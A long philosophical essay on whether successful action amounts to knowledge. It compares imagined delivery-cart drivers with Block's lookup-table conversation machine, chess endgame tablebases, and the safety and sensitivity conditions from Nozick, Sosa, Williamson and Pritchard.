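In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes detection from robust tracking. A detection system links a response to one cue. An animal that tracks something robustly can register it through several cues, so it can often still respond correctly when one of them is missing or misleading. Detection takes few resources and works well where the cue and the thing that matters nearly always go together, as horizontally polarized light and water presumably did before people made asphalt and plastic. Robust tracking is more worth the resources it takes where the cue is less reliable, for example because predators or parasites disguise themselves.

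Sterelny's contrast explains why success in a stable environment reveals so little about the mechanism behind it. But the contrast would not work as a definition of knowledge, and Sterelny did not offer it as one. Like the mayfly, the sign reader at the fork relies on a single cue, and it would go wrong if someone had turned the sign round. It is far more flexible than the mayfly because it can interpret unfamiliar arrows. Most people would still say that it knows where the depot is, despite its reliance on one sign. A commuter who also recognized the depot's chimney and the smell of its diesel would be harder to fool, but that seems to be a difference of degree.

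### Why the wiring is there

Fred Dretske's objection to crediting reflexes with reasons applies however many cues they use. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he discusses moths that take evasive action when they hear a bat's ultrasonic cries. A state C in the moth's nervous system indicates that a bat is near and causes a movement, M. The bat's cry explains why C occurred at that moment, but Dretske asks why C causes M rather than some other movement, and whether the fact that C indicates a bat helps explain this.

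He argues that although C carries information about bats, that information does not explain an individual moth's behaviour. C causes M because the moth's genes built its nerves that way, and the moth has those genes because ancestors with such wiring survived to reproduce. If every bat had vanished a week before this moth hatched, C would indicate nothing about bats, but the moth would still develop the same wiring and dive at the same sounds.

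By contrast, a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits learns to avoid butterflies that look like it. A state that indicates such butterflies now controls what the bird does, and it gained that control because of what it indicated when the bird fell ill. Dretske holds that the content of this state therefore helps to explain the behaviour, as the content of a belief should. Ramsey's chicken would count as having a belief for the same reason. Dretske had earlier analysed knowledge, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), as belief caused or sustained by information. On that analysis, if the moth's state is not a belief, the moth doesn't know that a bat is near, however reliable its ears are.

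Much depends on the claim that selection does not explain why an individual moth has its wiring. Elliott Sober had made a similar point in 1984 about a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission policy explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can. The haulage firm's carts fit this pattern, but moths may not. Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988 that complex traits evolve in many steps, and that selection for each step makes the next more likely to arise. If so, selection is part of the reason a moth with this wiring could exist at all, whereas the haulage firm only sorted carts that other people had already made.

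It is also unclear why the individual's lifetime should matter so much. Once the bird has learned to avoid monarchs, its avoidance may be as automatic as the moth's dive, and it would persist even if every monarch became harmless overnight. In both animals, a past connection between an internal state and the world explains the present wiring. Dretske has to answer that the bird's connection was part of its own history. That is a reasonable requirement for something to count as the bird's own reason for its behaviour, but it is less clear that knowledge requires it.

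Ruth Millikan, whose denial of thoughts to Swampman also rested on his lack of an evolutionary history, holds that selection can give an inner state content. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989), she argues that a state's content depends on the mechanism that uses it. The content is the condition that had to hold in the past for that mechanism to succeed at what selection favoured it for. Laying eggs helped mayflies reproduce when there was water below, while polarized light by itself did nothing for the eggs. So the state that prompts a mayfly to lay means, roughly, that there is water here, and it is false when the mayfly is over asphalt.

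Millikan's account allows that the mayfly on the road made a mistake, which it would not have made if its state merely indicated polarized light. The account resembles Ramsey's account of what beliefs are about, but adds that evolution settles which successes count. It gives the state a content that can be true or false, but a true content is not enough for knowledge. Nor does the account require the insect to understand much. Millikan was among the philosophers who repeated the *Sphex* story, and Keijzer quotes her as saying that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity".

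### Whose knowledge it might be

Neither Dretske nor Millikan discusses a driver that always turns left, but their accounts give different results for one. The haulage firm's surviving carts turn left because somebody built them that way, and nothing any cart has encountered contributed to that, so Dretske would not say they turn left for a reason. Millikan's account could give the carts' internal state a meaning, if sorting by a firm can substitute for natural selection. A fork puts the cart into a state that makes it turn left, and this has led to deliveries only when the depot was on the left. The state might therefore mean that the depot is on the left here, which would be false at any fork where the depot is on the right.

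Perhaps the knowledge belongs to the process that produced the carts. Lorenz came to see evolution similarly, and in *Behind the Mirror* (1973) he treated adaptation as a gain in knowledge, so that even the form of a fish's fin reflects facts about water. This is a helpful way to describe where the fit between an organism and its surroundings comes from, but natural selection doesn't meet the first clause of bare success because it has no goals. The haulage firm has a goal, but it need not know where the depot is, since its managers might never have seen the fork and might only have counted deliveries.

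If an engineer consulted a map and set the driver to turn left, the engineer knew where the depot was. For many machines, it seems right to say that the knowledge belongs to the designer and the machine only carries it out. This cannot be a general answer, since nobody designed the moth. The engineer's knowledge also does not prevent the driver from knowing where the depot is, just as a teacher's knowledge does not prevent a pupil from knowing the same thing.

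In the case of the sorted carts, quite possibly nobody knows where the depot is. The depot's position explains why the firm still runs these carts and not the others, but that explanation doesn't require any person or cart to have found out where it is.

The case for crediting the driver itself with knowledge is strongest in the version with the engineer. The depot's position caused the engineer to choose the setting, so the setting might count as a stored record of one fact, which the driver acts on. The driver can take no notice of the depot while turning and still know where it is. A person who learned yesterday that the depot is on the left, and drives there today without looking at the sign, would also go wrong if someone had moved it overnight, but if nobody has, the person knows where it is. However, the person can also use that knowledge in other ways, such as giving directions. If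 they came back to the fork along the right-hand branch, they would turn right to reach the depot. The fixed driver would turn left there too, and drive away from it.

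## Success by lookup table

A different sign at the fork could have made the table driver turn right, so its success was not due to coincidence or habit. The guesser and the fixed driver would fail some trials at varied forks, but a table driver would pass them all if its stored photographs covered every sign it met.

### What a table can copy

Let O be a finite set of inputs, A a finite set of actions, and H the set of all histories of between 1 and T inputs. A policy π assigns an action π(h) to each history h in H. A lookup-table policy stores that assignment entry by entry, as the list

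L = {(h, π(h)) : h ∈ H}.

Given a history, it finds the pair that starts with that history and performs the action stored beside it. It does no other computation.

Since O and T are finite, H is finite too, so for every policy over H there is a lookup table that gives the same action for every history, however much reasoning the original policy involves. The table can store probabilities instead of single actions if the policy uses chance, and it can store pauses if the policy pauses to think. So no test of behaviour alone, up to length T, can distinguish the table from the computation it copies. An observer would have to look inside, or wait until the history grew longer than T, where the table has no entry.

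The drawback is size. Suppose a system makes 50 yes-or-no observations and then reports whether more than half of them were "yes". A table needs an entry for every possible sequence of 50, which comes to

2⁵⁰ = 1,125,899,906,842,624, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

A counting rule needs only a few lines. It starts at zero, adds one for each "yes", and checks at the end whether the total is above 25. The running total fits in six bits of memory. For 100 observations, the total needs seven bits, while the table needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries.

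The table driver could in principle match the sign reader even on unfamiliar arrows. If its camera produces images of 32 × 32 pixels, with each pixel black or white, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A table listing the correct turn for each image would handle any arrow that the sign reader could make out through the same camera.

### Block's machine

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy saw in 1956 that such tables posed a problem for the Turing test. A machine passes this test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports their view that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

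The philosopher Ned Block turned the point into a full argument in 1981. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to a series of verbal inputs, whatever they may be. The argument of Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, goes roughly as follows:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. Some of those strings are conversations in which one party's contributions all make sense. A large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
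3. A very simple machine could converse from the list. When the judge types A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on.
4. This machine can therefore respond sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
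6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on the processing that produces the responses.

Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, a simple search through an enormous memory, does not produce intelligence. He does not require intelligent beings to process information as humans do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their psychology worked differently. His argument also applies beyond typing. If a Martian's eyes passed on a series of black-and-white dot pictures, there would be finitely many series of a given length, and a team could list those too.

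By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason, and he does not discuss whether the machine knows anything. Using his argument against the definition of knowledge as successful action therefore takes another step, from lacking thought to lacking knowledge. If a judge asks for the capital of France and the machine types "Paris", it has answered correctly, and it would have answered differently for Spain. But if it has no thoughts at all, it presumably doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France. This step is less secure than it looks, because a person can know a fact by heart without doing any reasoning when asked.

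### Tables too large to exist

Block knew that his machine was physically absurd. He starts from an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might use a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. McDermott limits the judge to messages of at most 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still finds about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

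Levesque makes the same point with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* Someone who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section within it for each possible second number, and so on through all twenty numbers, ending at the sum. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰). A smaller edition with 10²⁰ entries would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random list.

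Book B is a pamphlet-sized book containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, carrying as necessary. Levesque argues that whoever memorizes Book B has learned to add, even without realizing that the symbols stand for numbers. He directs this argument against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces convincing Chinese replies by following a rule book. If nobody can fake sums of twenty numbers without in effect adding them, Levesque sees little reason to think anyone could fake unrestricted conversation.

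Both of Levesque's books contain tables, so a table alone can't disqualify Book A. A third book has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the reader uses it repeatedly to work down the list. Levesque counts this as addition too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the reader had memorized every answer, Levesque would say the reader didn't know how to add. The one-step procedure doesn't show how to add a longer list, whereas Book B would need perhaps one more page to do so.

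Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that intelligence requires efficiency. In 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper, Daniel Dennett proposed that sensible responses show intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially. The resources a task requires grow exponentially with its length n if each extra step multiplies them, as in 2ⁿ, and polynomially if they stay within some fixed power of n, such as n².

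Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finds this sort of reply to Searle extremely interesting. To explain how a compact program could hold a long conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. But the reply would also imply that a table lacks a mind while an efficient program with the same responses has one, *because* it is efficient. Aaronson takes no position on that and uses the distinction to make a more modest point. Since a finite table could pass the Turing test, anyone who says that no computer could ever pass has to argue from limited resources and not from what is computable in principle.

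Block answers Dennett with a dilemma. If intelligence requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may not qualify, since human brains may only delay it long enough to manage ordinary tasks. If delaying it is enough, some cleverly compressed version of the machine might qualify too. He also imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so longer conversations need not cause exponential growth, yet Block thinks it arguably has no intelligence. Far fewer readers are likely to share that verdict than the one about the toaster. But Block seems right in his main point against Dennett, that a limit on search is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes that behaviour is not enough.

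### Whether impossibility is an answer

Block replies to the objection about size that his machine only needs to be logically possible. He takes his opponents to be analysing the concept of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such an analysis. A definition of "bachelor" that counted a man with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ wives as a bachelor would be wrong, even though no man could have that many wives.

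Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot object that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that any machine in the actual world that does well in the test thinks, so a machine that couldn't exist here is irrelevant.

Each side is right about a different claim. The size of the table is no defence of bare success as a definition of knowledge. It is a good defence of bare success as a rule for inferring knowledge from results, provided the range of possible inputs is vast and the tests sample it fairly. For example, a device that correctly adds a thousand random lists of twenty ten-digit numbers isn't using Book A. Flint, who wanted to find out what a robot vacuum cleaner had learned, could use that inference.

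The argument that a lookup table would be too large to build is weak for small tasks. A table with a one-bit answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no observations would take up about 141 terabytes, which is large but buildable. And a tester who checks only a few hundred inputs cannot rule out a table that covers just those inputs.

### Who did the thinking

Another complaint is that Block's machine only passes on the thoughts of the people who wrote its list. Block agrees, and says that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his games comes from the grandmasters.

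McDermott thinks this undermines the example. If an actor answered the judge live through the machine, that would obviously be cheating. Suppose instead that an enormous troupe recorded a reply to every possible next message, and the machine played whichever one fit. The troupe could work two or three messages ahead, and eventually record everything before the judge arrives. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, and concludes that such a table can't show that sensible conversation might come from something mindless.

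Block wrote in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. That is reasonable as a claim about intelligence, but an accidental origin would matter to knowledge. If the table had come together by chance, "Paris" would be the right entry for the capital of France only by coincidence, much as Swampman's memory of the depot is accurate only by accident.

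McDermott also describes how a table might come about without actors or accidents. Suppose a program correctly models Aunt Bertha's mind. A compiler, which translates programs into a form machines can run, sometimes speeds up a program by writing out the steps of a loop one after another. If a compiler did this for every possible hour of conversation, it would turn the model into a giant tree of "if" statements equivalent to Block's table. Each step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would lose its intelligence. So anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the table.

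The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing changes. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but a single grain is not a heap. When a compiler expands the counting rule into 2⁵⁰ stored answers, the counter that went up by one with every "yes" disappears. The compiler did the counting when it filled in the answers, before anyone made an observation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the common suspicion that a huge table is cheating because somebody has already packed the computation into it.

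McDermott is more persuasive about the source of the toaster verdict. People tend to picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding them, and then ascribe the clerk's ignorance to the whole system. Block admits that intuitions about such systems are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out that someone the size of a molecule, standing inside a human brain, might find it absurd that the bouncing molecules amounted to anyone's experience. Block replies that he can identify the source of his verdict, which is the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. But he does not say how much richer the processing would have to be to change that verdict.

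In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami rejected Block's reasoning. He agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. Recent news is one obvious place to look for a difference in behaviour. Block concedes that a list made last year would contain no sensible opinion about this week's events, but replies that Robinson Crusoe was intelligent without any news. This is a fair defence of his claim about intelligence, but an observer can still conclude that the machine knows nothing about this week beyond what the judge has typed.

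### Chess endgames

Very large tables that allow perfect play exist for chess endgames. An endgame tablebase covers every position with a given small number of pieces, counting the kings, and records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly. Most also record a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate.

Programmers compute these tables backwards from checkmate, a method that Richard Bellman proposed in 1965. For king and queen against king, a program first generates all the positions, discarding mirror images and rotations, which leaves fewer than 40,000. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. It repeats these two steps, getting one move further from checkmate each time, until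 it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to compute the smaller tables first.

The table gives the sizes of the Syzygy tablebases, which Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo extended to seven pieces in 2018.

| Pieces | Positions | Size of files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 979.6 MB |
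| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 160.2 GB |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 TB |

An earlier seven-piece set from Moscow State University, which records the distance to checkmate, took up 140 terabytes. Nobody has finished the full eight-piece set, which would cover about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions.

The seven-piece Syzygy files use only about a third of a bit per position because they are compressed, which works only when entries follow patterns. A program that reads them does slightly more than find an entry. It has to list the legal moves, look up the position each one leads to, and unpack the entry for that position. But it does not search ahead or judge whether a king is safe.

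Such a program plays perfectly in every position it covers, meaning it never lets a win become a draw or a draw become a loss. The tables leave out positions where castling is still possible. Some of the wins take more than five hundred moves, and in several endings the tables proved a win where experts had expected a draw.

### Whether a tablebase knows that a position is won

If bare success is enough for knowledge, then the lookup table has knowledge, or at least the program using it does. The program has the goal of winning, as far as any chess program has goals. It makes a move and wins, and the move is right because the new position is lost for the opponent.

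The case for this answer is stronger than the case for crediting the guesser or the fixed driver. The entry is "won" because the position is won, and a calculation from the rules of chess established this. The program also gives a different answer when the position is different. It doesn't reason when it answers, but neither does a person who has learned that 8 × 7 = 56. Levesque notes that people memorize such products, and nobody thinks this shows that they don't know them. A mathematician who proved a theorem years ago and has forgotten the proof may still know that the theorem is true.

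On the other hand, a printed table of logarithms doesn't know any logarithms. This is a reason not to credit the files alone with knowledge, but a program that uses them to choose moves is not much like a printed table. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raise a more serious objection, which McDermott quotes while rejecting their use of it against Block's machine. They say that someone who can find a square root only by looking it up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. Similarly, a chess player who knows that a position is won can often explain that the enemy king is cut off or that a pawn will promote. The program has only a code that ranks one move above another. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a player could start working out the consequences, but the program's stored draws by stalemate would all be wrong.

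These points count heavily against saying that the program understands chess, but less against saying that it knows that this position is won. A grandmaster who consults the tablebase about a win that takes five hundred moves knows that the position is won, even though the grandmaster may be unable to give any reason beyond the moves themselves. Levesque's verdict on the memorized sums similarly suggests that a person who had memorized the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would not know how to add, but could still know what any particular pair adds up to.

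If that is right, Block's machine is a better counterexample to defining intelligence by behaviour than the table driver is to defining knowledge by success. If someone paired the photographs with the correct turns, the driver's turn depends on which way the arrow points, and the arrow points left because the depot is on the left. The driver could not handle a sign that is not in its photographs, but whether it knows which road to take today is much harder to settle.

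## Safety and sensitivity

The guesser could easily have turned the wrong way at the fork. The fixed driver could not easily have done so, but it would have turned left even if the depot had been on the right. Epistemologists have a condition to exclude each fault. A success is *safe* if the system could not easily have gone wrong, and *sensitive* if the system would have believed or done something else if the relevant fact had been false. Both conditions are modal, so they concern other possible worlds as well as the actual one.

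### Two conditions that look alike

Write B(p) for "S believes that p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if the one were the case, the other would be". For belief, the conditions are:

S's belief that p is **sensitive** when, if p were false, S would not believe p (¬p □→ ¬B(p)). It is **safe** when, if S were to believe p, p would be true (B(p) □→ p).

Safety and sensitivity would be equivalent if they used an ordinary "if … then", but they are counterfactuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates the difference with an example from David Lewis. Boris stayed away from a party to avoid Olga, who went and would have been glad to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

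S's belief that p is safe if p is true in all the worlds close to the actual one where S believes it. The belief is sensitive if S does not believe p in the closest worlds where p is false, however far away they are. Suppose someone believes that she is not a brain in a vat, fed experiences by scientists. If no world where she is a brain in a vat is close, her belief is safe. It is not sensitive, because she would still believe it if she were a brain in a vat.

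A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her actual belief is not safe.

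These conditions apply to beliefs, which a driver may not have, so they must be adapted to apply to action. Let S, G, A and F be the system, goal, action and fact from the definition of bare success, and let M be the mechanism by which S chose A.

S's action A is safe if, in all or nearly all close worlds where S uses M in pursuit of G, whatever S does brings about G. It is sensitive if S would not have done A had F been false and S still used M.

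Duncan Pritchard's account of luck already comes close to a notion of safe action, because it covers events in general. On this account, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to them and happens in the actual world, but not in a wide class of nearby worlds with the same relevant initial conditions. Someone is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses them by a metre, and luckier if it misses by a centimetre. Arriving at a depot can be lucky in the same sense.

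If F could easily have been false, an action that succeeds in all close worlds is also sensitive. In the close worlds where F is false and S uses M, S must still reach G, and because doing A would not achieve that, S must do something else. But if F is false only in distant worlds, safety does not limit what S does there.

### Nozick's tracking conditions

Robert Nozick made sensitivity prominent in a 1981 book. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter from it, proposes that S knows that p when:

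1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

The third condition is sensitivity, and philosophers usually call the fourth *adherence*. Nozick takes adherence to mean that S would also have believed p if things had been slightly different and p had still been true, so it requires more than p being true and S believing it. Nozick says that a belief *tracks* the truth when it meets all four conditions.

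Nozick added adherence because of a case in which scientists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, giving that person the true belief that he or she is floating in a tank. The belief is sensitive, since the person would not have it outside the tank. But it is not adherent, since the scientists could just as well have given the person a different belief in the tank, so Nozick denies that it is knowledge.

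The conditions also have to specify a method. Nozick imagines a grandmother who sees that her grandson can walk. If he couldn't, her relatives would have told her he was fine, to spare her anxiety, and she would have believed them. She seems to fail the sensitivity condition even though she plainly knows that he can walk. Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017), in *Methods Matter*, give Nozick's revised version, in which M is the method S actually uses:

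- If p were false and S used M to arrive at a belief about whether p, S would not believe p via M.
- If p were true and S used M to arrive at a belief about whether p, S would believe p via M.

In the case that is now relevant, the grandson is unable to walk but his grandmother still sees him, so she would notice that he can't walk.

John Williams and Neil Sinhababu claim to have found a belief that meets even these conditions without being knowledge. At 4:00, a clock that has always been reliable jumps to 5:00 and then runs backwards for an hour. Someone wakes at 4:30, when the clock happens to be right, and believes it. A minute later the clock would have shown 4:29, so if it had not been 4:30, this person would not have believed that it was. Clarke and colleagues reply that Nozick meant the method to be reliable for other answers too, and that this clock is wrong at every other moment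 of the hour. This requirement is sensible but not obvious from the wording of the conditions.

### Three versions of safety

Around 2000, several epistemologists replaced sensitivity with safety. The three best-known versions differ in how much error they tolerate and in which errors count:

- **Ernest Sosa:** there is no close world where S believes p by the same method and p is false.
- **Timothy Williamson:** someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". A similar case may involve a slightly different proposition, or a slightly different basis for believing it.
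- **Duncan Pritchard:** when S forms a belief in the same way, it is true in most nearby worlds and in all the very close ones.

None of these versions treats safety as a low probability of error. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) describes Lottie, who has a ticket in a lottery with very long odds. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds that she has lost. She is right, but she doesn't know that she has lost. She would have known if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more probable than a win.

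Pritchard's explanation is that a world where Lottie wins is very close, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. He thinks a misprint would require more to go wrong, because newspapers check their pages carefully. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a glitch in a typesetting machine might be a smaller change than seven balls falling into the right slots.

Williamson appeals to how people ordinarily talk about danger. If someone is safe from X's gun, from Y's gun and from everyone else's, they are safe from gunfire. That inference would fail if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up.

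### The four drivers again

Safety and sensitivity separate some of the four drivers that bare success treated alike.

| Driver | Safe? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | No | No |
| Fixed driver | Yes | No |
| Table driver | Yes | Yes, if it has a photograph of a sign pointing right |
| Sign reader | Yes | Yes |

The guesser's arrival is unsafe because the coin could easily have landed tails. Its turn is also insensitive, because the coin has no connection to the depot and might still have landed heads if the depot had been on the right.

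The fixed driver would have turned left in every close world, and the depot is on the left in all of them because nobody was about to move it. The driver's arrival is therefore safe. But the driver would also have turned left if the depot had been on the right, so its turn is not sensitive.

Piller (2017), in *Beware of Safety*, gives a reason not to be impressed by this kind of safety, distinguishing a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error. People who ask a question want to be able to get the right answer, whatever it is, which requires them to be sensitive to the differences that matter. The fixed driver lacks this ability.

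The sign reader meets both the safety and sensitivity conditions, provided that whoever put up the sign would have pointed it to the right if the depot had been on the right. If a passer-by instead stood the fallen sign back up facing a random direction, the sign reader fails both. The two conditions therefore exclude a coincidence that the justified true belief requirement allowed.

On the same assumption, the table driver is sensitive as long as its photographs include the sign pointing right, paired with a right turn. Without that photograph, it is insensitive if it turns left by default when nothing matches. If it stops instead, it is sensitive, because it would not have turned left, though it would not have reached the depot either. The table driver's safety depends on whether it also has photographs of today's sign as it might easily have looked, for example with mud on it or in low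 sun.

A driver using a table that covered every possible image would make the same turn as the sign reader in all of these worlds. Neither safety nor sensitivity could then distinguish the two drivers unless it treated their mechanisms differently. Anyone who thinks the table driver knows less than the sign reader will need a different kind of condition.

### The bag in the chute

Sensitivity excludes the fixed driver, but it also excludes much ordinary knowledge. In an example from Sosa that Pritchard retells, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise building. A few minutes later he believes, correctly, that the bag is in the basement. He has every reason to think the chute works, and most people would say he knows where the bag is. But if a workman had just damaged the chute and the bag had got stuck, Ernie would still have believed it was in the basement.

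Pritchard argues that safety handles the case better than sensitivity does, because whether Ernie's belief is safe depends on the same details that affect people's judgements about whether he knew. His belief was safe if the chute was clear, but if the bag almost caught on a snag, his belief was unsafe and it no longer seems right to say that he knew.

Ernie's counterpart at the fork is a person who has driven to the depot for years and no longer looks at the sign. If the firm had moved the depot last weekend without telling anyone, this person would still have turned left. By the standard of sensitivity, they know no more about where the depot is than the fixed driver does. A defender could answer that if the depot had been on the right, it would have been there for years and the person would have learned that. But philosophers usually assess counterfactuals by keeping the past as it was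 until shortly before the change. On that approach, a world where the depot moved last weekend is closer than one with years of different history.

An example from Jonathan Vogel is harder still for sensitivity. A golf fan knows that not all 72 players in the Masters will score a hole-in-one on the same difficult hole in the first round. If they were all going to, the fan would still believe that they weren't. A defender of sensitivity might say that the fan knows only that this is overwhelmingly improbable, and that Ernie knows only that the bag has very probably arrived. This reply is consistent and fits what people say about Lottie, but it implies that people know much less than they think about anything they haven't observed.

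Sensitivity still has defenders. Zalabardo (2017), in *Safety, sensitivity and differential support*, argues that some true beliefs are safe but insensitive and should not count as knowledge. If the fixed driver had beliefs, its belief about the depot would be a good candidate for such a case.

### Red barns

Saul Kripke's objection concerns what people can deduce from what they know. In *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, Adams and Clarke describe Peg, who is looking at a red barn in a place that also has convincing fake barns. The fakes can't be red, but they can be other colours. If there had been no red barn in front of her, Peg would not have believed there was one. But if there had been no barn at all, she might have seen a white fake and taken it for a barn. Nozick's theory therefore seems to imply that Peg knows there is a red barn there but doesn't know there is a barn.

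This violates *closure*, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by competently deducing things from what they already know. Nozick rejected closure in some cases, holding that people can know that they have hands without knowing that they are not handless brains in vats. Peg's case is harder to accept, because the deduction from "red barn" to "barn" is trivial and involves no skeptical scenario.

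Adams and Clarke reply that Kripke overlooked the method. Peg forms both beliefs by recognizing the look of a red barn, and that method could not have led her to mistake a white fake for a barn. They cite sticklebacks, which detect their rivals in the mating season by a red marking, as evidence that such narrow methods exist in nature and are not invented to save the theory. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* instead requires a belief to rest on reasons that would not have obtained if the belief had been false, and argues that this version of sensitivity preserves closure.

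Safety has the same difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Murphy changed the colours in the barn case in 2005 so that all the fakes are red and some of the real barns are blue. Mary sees a blue barn. Her belief that she is looking at a blue barn is true in every close world where she holds it, but her belief that she is looking at a barn is false in some close worlds, because there she is looking at a red fake.

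### The thermometer and the hidden helper

A system can be certain to succeed and still seem not to know. Pritchard's example is Temp, who judges a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a range. But whenever Temp looks, a helper hiding in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. Temp is right every time and could not easily have been wrong. Even so, it's hard to accept that he knows the temperature from reading a broken thermometer.

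Pritchard argues that the fit runs in the wrong direction, because Temp's beliefs ought to follow the temperature, but the temperature follows the reading that gives him his beliefs. Piller similarly calls it cheating to make a belief true by changing the world. A man who believes that someone in his department owns a Ford could make sure he is right by buying one, but this would show no skill at finding things out.

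Sensitivity doesn't exclude Temp either. If the helper never fails, the room would have been at a different temperature only if the thermometer had read differently, and Temp would then have believed that reading instead. Pritchard thinks no modal condition can solve the problem, because such conditions only require beliefs to match the facts across a range of worlds. He therefore also requires that the success come from the believer's own ability.

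Reflexes can be made to succeed in the same way. Suppose a town planner knows that the fixed driver always turns left, and so puts every depot in town on the left-hand road. The driver now succeeds at every fork in town, although nothing about the driver has changed.

Even the guesser can meet both conditions while still tossing a coin, if the depot is moved to match the toss. Suppose the depot is a parked lorry, and a hidden dispatcher watches the coin and moves the lorry to whichever road the toss selects. The guesser's arrival is now safe, because it would reach the lorry however the coin landed. Its turn is also sensitive, because the lorry would have been on the right only if the coin had landed tails, and then the guesser would have turned right.

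An agent can legitimately change the world to suit its goal by acting, as a cart constantly does by steering itself back to the centre of its lane. Here, however, the planner and the dispatcher make the changes, and the drivers contribute nothing that would help them without those changes.

A defender of safety could ask how dependable the helper is. If Temp's helper could easily have fallen asleep, Temp's beliefs are unsafe after all. If nothing could easily have stopped the helper, the thermometer, the heating and the helper together resemble a dependable instrument. Temp doesn't know how it works, but neither do most people who trust ordinary thermometers. This argument has some force, but it would equally make the coin a dependable sign of where the lorry is, so anyone who credits Temp with knowledge on these grounds should credit the guesser too.

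Avram Hiller and Ram Neta gave another counterexample in 2007, this time without a helper. They changed Gettier's case so that Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Jones does not own a Ford, but the inferred belief is true in every close world because Brown has no musical talent. Smith has no evidence about Brown's talent, so he is right only by luck.

Schwarz (2020), in the blog post *Epistemic luck*, imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict that two asteroids will not collide. The prediction is correct, but Newton's laws get the trajectories wrong, and the reason the asteroids miss each other involves general relativity. The belief is arguably true in all nearby worlds, but it is not knowledge. Schwarz concludes that the relevant luck has little to do with close worlds, and that it arises when someone relies on a false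 assumption and the evidence would not support the conclusion without it.

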